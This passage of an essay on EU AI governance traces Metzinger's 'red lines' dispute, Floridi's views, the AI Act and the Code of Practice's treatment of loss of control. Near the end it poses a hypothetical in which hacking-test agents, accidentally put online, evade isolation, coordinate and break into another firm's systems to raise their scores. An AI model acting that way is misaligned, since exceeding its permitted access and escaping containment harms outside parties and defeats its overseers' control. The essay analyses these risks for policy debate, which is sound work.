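Metzinger mostly blames industry for the cut to long-term risk, though his best evidence concerns the removal of the term "red lines". The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these red lines, meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member of the group, gave a similar account and named the head of DigitalEurope as a leading opponent of the term.

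All four topics appear in the December draft, but already as "critical concerns" on which the members had not agreed. Metzinger complained that the final text no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. This is slightly too strong because, as Smuha points out, the Guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and state that a system should not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. But they leave the developer to decide whether such a trade-off exists, which a red line would have settled in advance.

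In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion piece published the same week, Metzinger called the Guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best text on the subject in the world. He uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies organise and encourage ethical debate to delay or prevent binding law. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, quotes Metzinger's complaint that the text had lost its real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. Häggström had worked with Metzinger on late additions that the group didn't accept. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021), Metzinger still held mainly the business representatives responsible for stifling more serious approaches, and gave his rejected call for professorships in applied ethics as an example.

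The charge that industry removed the red lines is fairly credible because two named members, Metzinger and Pachl, support it. Neither offers comparable detail about industry's part in cutting the passage on long-term risk. Companies supplied nearly half the group's members, and some may well have welcomed that cut, but Smuha's description of mixed camps fits the dispute over long-term risk better.

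The broader accusation, that the Guidelines served to delay regulation, is partly right. In November 2018 the group paused its work on the policy recommendations because it feared finishing the Guidelines late, and Klöver and Fanta observe that the delay suited the companies. But the group published the recommendations in June 2019, asking the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and to consider compulsory audits and advance checks for systems that could seriously affect people's lives.

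### Floridi's defence

A month after the Guidelines appeared, Floridi replied to their critics, including Metzinger, in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. He addressed the criticisms that the Guidelines were weak because nobody could enforce them, and that they were too general to add anything to the many existing lists of principles.

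Floridi answered the first objection by saying that AI needs both law and ethics. The Guidelines assume that existing EU law applies, and ethics can help to shape new laws or guide people where there are none. Something the law permits may also be unethical, such as leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm without supervision or explanation. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that voluntary ethics is worthless, but it doesn't answer Metzinger, who wanted the group to say plainly which uses of AI were unacceptable. Floridi's medical example would have made a reasonable red line.

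Floridi largely accepted the second charge, that the Guidelines were not very original, but wrote that originality would have been worrying after more than half a century of discussion. More than 70 sets of principles already existed, and he feared a "supermarket" in which organisations would pick whichever principles justified what they were already doing. A single authoritative standard would make that harder. He also wrote that AI4People's research had informed the Guidelines' principles, and repeated its warning that people may misuse, overuse or underuse AI.

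Floridi didn't discuss long-term risk, although Metzinger had complained about that loss in an article Floridi cited. Much of Floridi's reasoning would still apply to long-term risk. He argued that people should not work out by trial and error which decisions to delegate to AI or how to keep control of it. He called "innovate first, fix later" a mistake that could do great harm, and gave climate change and social media's effect on democracy as warnings. An AI system that people could no longer correct or stop would be an even clearer case, because nobody could fix it later.

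At the end of the piece, Floridi disclosed his funding from Google, alongside British and EU public grants, and noted that the company was also a member of the expert group. Klöver and Fanta also mention that he had recently been willing to serve on Google's ethics board. Readers have reason to keep these ties in mind when he defends the Guidelines against a critic who says that industry weakened them. But the ties are a poor explanation for the footnote about "unrealistic" examples, because Google owned DeepMind, a laboratory whose stated aim was to build general AI.

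## The 2023 book and the return of loss of control in EU law

Floridi had no committee to satisfy when he wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), so the book is better evidence of his own priorities than the AI4People paper or the Guidelines. It still isn't quite a solo work, because most of its chapters rework earlier articles, many of which he wrote with colleagues, and he says those colleagues could all count as co-authors of the book's ideas.

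### The plan of the book

Floridi covers the past, present and future of AI in the three chapters of Part One and argues for his theory of agency without intelligence. He then asks, in the ten chapters of Part Two, how people can use this new kind of agency well or badly.

Floridi starts with the five principles, in a chapter based on his 2019 paper with Cowls, then describes five ways organisations evade them. They shop around for principles that suit them, advertise good works they have barely begun, use talk of ethics to delay legislation, do abroad what stricter rules forbid at home, or neglect ethics where it seems to bring little return. Metzinger accused companies of using the Guidelines in almost exactly the third way, so he and Floridi at least agree that this tactic exists.

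The next chapter divides ethics in two. Hard ethics helps people decide what the law should be, including when to change a bad law. Soft ethics concerns what a company should do beyond obeying good laws already in place. Floridi compares obeying the law to playing by the rules, and soft ethics to playing well enough to win. Soft ethics suits questions where the law leaves some choice, such as how much customer data to collect. It would be a poor way to deal with loss of control, because a company can ignore it without breaking any law. A duty not to build a system that nobody can stop would have to come from hard ethics.

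In one chapter, Floridi sorts the ethical concerns about algorithms into six types, from decisions based on weak evidence to the difficulty of tracing who is responsible. Another chapter deals with crime, including fraud and the manipulation of financial markets. Later chapters cover AI for social good, how AI harms and helps the climate, and its use to support the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals.

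Chapter 10 reworks the 2018 AI4People paper. The publisher's summary describes it as a chapter on AI for social good, but the chapter's section titles repeat the paper's four pairs of opportunities and risks, and it includes the 20 recommendations and the warning about underuse. Writing alone five years later, Floridi kept the scheme much as it was, which supports the view that its categories were largely his.

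The chapter on crime probably comes closest to discussing loss of control. It is based on an article that Floridi wrote with Thomas King and others, who list "emergence" among the threats. They mean that artificial agents may behave in more sophisticated ways than their designers expected, and that groups of them may coordinate without anyone planning it. They treat this as a problem for criminal law, since it is hard to convict anybody of a crime that nobody intended. But they are describing machines that do things people didn't ask for, a danger that doesn't require superintelligence.

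### Where the argument about superintelligence went

No chapter title in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions superintelligence or catastrophe, but Floridi seems to have planned to include his case against superintelligence and then dropped it on reviewers' advice. He explains in the preface that anonymous reviewers recommended removing several short chapters, which he put online instead. One of them was very probably his long 2022 attack on Singularitarians, in which he objected to colleagues who said "not yet". He refers there to a Churchill quotation he had used in "the preface to this book", and the same quotation is in the 2023 preface.

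Some of that case may have survived in chapter 3, on the future of AI, which draws on two earlier articles. One is probably *AI and Its New Winter* (Floridi, 2020), an editorial about the periods when enthusiasm for AI collapses. Floridi reused its opening as the introduction to *Ethics, Governance, and Policies in Artificial Intelligence*, a collection he edited the following year. In that introduction, he calls people who spread myths about AI, including the myth of a superintelligence that dominates humanity, "sophists in search of headlines" who should apologise. He says the real risks are everyday manipulation of people's choices, pressure on privacy, cyberconflict, and organised crime's use of AI for money laundering and identity theft. He wants people to treat AI as a normal technology, "neither as a miracle nor as a plague".

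He also wrote of "another predictable winter" for AI, which didn't come. By the time he finished the book he was testing ChatGPT, and he included some of the results. Many specialists made the same modest mistake, but it matters a little more for Floridi because his calm about superintelligence depends on such forecasts.

His more detailed forecast in chapter 3 has done better. He contrasts chess, where the rules create every possible move, with football, where people could kick a ball before anyone wrote rules about it. If people can turn a task into something like chess, an AI system can produce its own training data by practising against itself and become the best player in the world. He also distinguishes difficult tasks, which take skill, such as ironing a shirt, from complex ones, which take a lot of computation. He expects people to keep redesigning the world to turn difficult tasks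 into complex ones. This fits AI's faster progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, than in housework.

Floridi also writes in the preface that careless development of digital technology can produce "monstrous mistakes, sometimes irreversible". He expects the gap between agency and intelligence to keep widening as AI succeeds, and says AI's pressing challenges come from that gap. Someone worried about loss of control could accept both statements. If machines will act with increasing effect while understanding nothing, and some mistakes are permanent, it seems natural to ask whether one of those mistakes could be a system that people can't stop.

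### Reviews from friends and a more sceptical reader

Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* opens an online discussion in which five scholars discuss the book and Floridi replies. Two of the five, Ugo Pagallo and Christoph Lütge, had helped write the AI4People paper, so their praise doesn't come from outsiders.

The most favourable review is by Pagallo, a legal scholar, who commends Floridi for taking underuse seriously when most scholars overlook it. He writes that underusing technology in health care may cost Italy between 1% and 2% of its national income. He also cites an American estimate that puts opportunity costs at about 15%, but that research measured the value of the time patients spend getting care. Underusing AI in hospitals may well be expensive, but the estimate isn't evidence of that.

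Pagallo mainly criticizes Floridi for overlooking soft law, the official guidelines and recommendations that supplement binding rules without the threat of punishment. The omission was worth noticing because the EU's most detailed treatment of loss of control would later come as soft law.

The ethicist Alessandro Blasimme is more sceptical. He gets the impression from the book that questioning the digital transformation "cannot stretch to the point of arresting it", or even of interfering with it much. On his reading, Floridi treats the process as irreversible and moves between deep philosophical questions and piecemeal ways of adapting. Floridi agrees that technological determinism and human agency are in tension, and hopes people can shape the process through better design. But in his reply to another contributor, he writes that the future will bring more of this "AI-fication", and that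 the only question is how people manage it.

Blasimme's objection is the most important one for catastrophic risk. Someone who thinks a technology might do irreversible harm will want at least the option of not building some version of it. Floridi's framework accommodates refusing particular uses, such as those on AI4People's list of tasks that people should not delegate, much more easily than refusing to build a more capable system at all.

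### What the AI Act took from the Guidelines

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would ban a few uses, impose strict requirements on high-risk ones such as deciding who gets into a university, and leave most others largely alone. Lütge and his co-author Alexander Kriebitz explain in the Syndicate symposium that the proposal combined two traditions. Ethicists had described what was troublesome about AI, such as its opacity and dependence on data, while lawmakers used fundamental rights to determine what would count as harm in a given setting. The combination works well when an identifiable person loses a job or a school place, but is less helpful for a model that has no particular use and might harm everyone at once.

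The lawmakers addressed general-purpose AI models during the negotiations, especially after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and added separate rules for them. They adopted the Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in June 2024.

The Act cites the Guidelines in recital 27, part of the explanatory text before the binding articles. The lawmakers list the seven requirements there as non-binding principles. They say that developers should build these into AI models where possible, and that the requirements should be a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. They don't list the Guidelines' four principles, the part that came most directly from AI4People. Floridi's influence on the text of the law was therefore rather indirect, although the two lists share much of their content.

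| In the Guidelines or their draft | In EU law |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | People must be able to override a high-risk system or stop it safely |
| Technical robustness and safety | High-risk systems must be accurate, resilient to errors and secure |
| Social scoring and facial recognition, as critical concerns | A ban on social scoring, and a ban with exceptions on live facial recognition by police in public places |
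| AI that conceals what it is | A duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Nothing, because the Act excludes military uses |
| Self-improving general AI, in a footnote | Part of systemic risk from general-purpose models |
| Artificial consciousness and moral agents, in the same footnote | Nothing |

Metzinger thus got some of his red lines five years later, in binding law. The lawmakers also separated the footnote's three examples, addressing the danger of general AI escaping control without mentioning conscious machines. Members of the expert group who wanted that danger addressed could have done the same in 2018.

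### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they could do to health, safety, security, rights or society. The law presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must then test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

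In recital 110, the lawmakers include loss of control among the risks that deserve attention. They mention "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might act in ways people did not intend. They also mention models that copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the footnote on self-improving AI that the expert group deleted. But a recital can only guide how people interpret the articles, and the binding definition of systemic risk does not mention control.

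The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking and self-improvement among the possible causes. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make it work) outside the company's control.

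Applying these rules doesn't require predicting superintelligence. The Code calls for evidence about what a particular model can do and tends to do, instead of the invented probabilities that Floridi complained about. A company can report that it found no sign of deception or self-copying. If it does find signs, they give it a better reason for caution than a thought experiment would.

Floridi's students and colleagues did not all share his view of what deserved attention. Marta Ziosi, whom he thanks in the book's acknowledgements, was a vice-chair of the group that worked on identifying and assessing systemic risks for the Code. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, chaired another group. Ziosi may not agree with Bengio, but she came from Floridi's research group and worked on rules for a danger Floridi considers science fiction.

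The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they obey the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The underlying duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market at that date comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Its rules on high-risk systems, which continue the Guidelines most directly, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to December 2027 or later. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

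### "Domain-specific" AI in 2026

The Guidelines described AI as domain-specific and dependent on human experts to specify its targets. That description was fair in 2019, but it also made long-term concerns look remote, because a system that can do only one task, such as reading X-rays, is unlikely to escape human control.

The first half of the description is out of date, because companies now run general-purpose models as agents that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. The second half is still partly true. People give agents their tasks but no longer specify every target along the way.

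To see why this matters, suppose a company tests how well a large group of its AI agents can hack. It tells them they are attacking a simulation and intends to keep them isolated from one another, but a configuration error connects them to the internet. The agents find a way to exchange messages, and they break into another firm's computers because they expect to find something there that will raise their scores.

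The company in this example set the task, but the agents chose the target themselves. They also coordinated without anyone planning it. The article on which Floridi's chapter on crime is based calls this danger "emergence".

Floridi would have a good answer, which is that people chose to build systems that can hack, ran them in large numbers, gave them false information about where they were and failed to seal off the test. Without the configuration error, the break-in would not have happened. On this view, the case is a larger version of Tay, in which mindless systems did damage because careless people put them in the wrong place. The company would be responsible, and talk of rogue machines would only help it avoid blame.

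That answer accounts for much of the harm, but not for the agents finding a way to communicate even though the company meant to isolate them from one another. Carelessness is also too common to treat as a separate problem from control. Companies will misconfigure things again, and a system that turns an ordinary mistake into a break-in at another organisation needs stronger safeguards than one that just stops working when misconfigured.

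The example also suggests a limit to Floridi's argument that machines succeed only inside an envelope. A robot that escaped from a car factory would soon get stuck, but a software agent may not. The agents in the example could leave the environment their developers had meant for them and keep working, because there are more computers outside it. The internet is already an envelope, and it reaches banks, hospitals and power stations.

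The Code faces a difficulty too, because it relies heavily on companies testing their models, and they could lose control of a model while testing it for dangerous abilities. Testing is still necessary, since companies would otherwise learn about a model's abilities only after its release, but a badly isolated test could endanger people who have nothing to do with it.

An imagined case can't show how often agents would behave like this, and it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming. Skill at hacking falls far short of outperforming people at almost everything, and developers might improve their safeguards as quickly as their models. But the example requires neither a mind in Floridi's sense nor superhuman intelligence, so someone who finds the examples in the Guidelines' footnote "unrealistic" could still take this one seriously.
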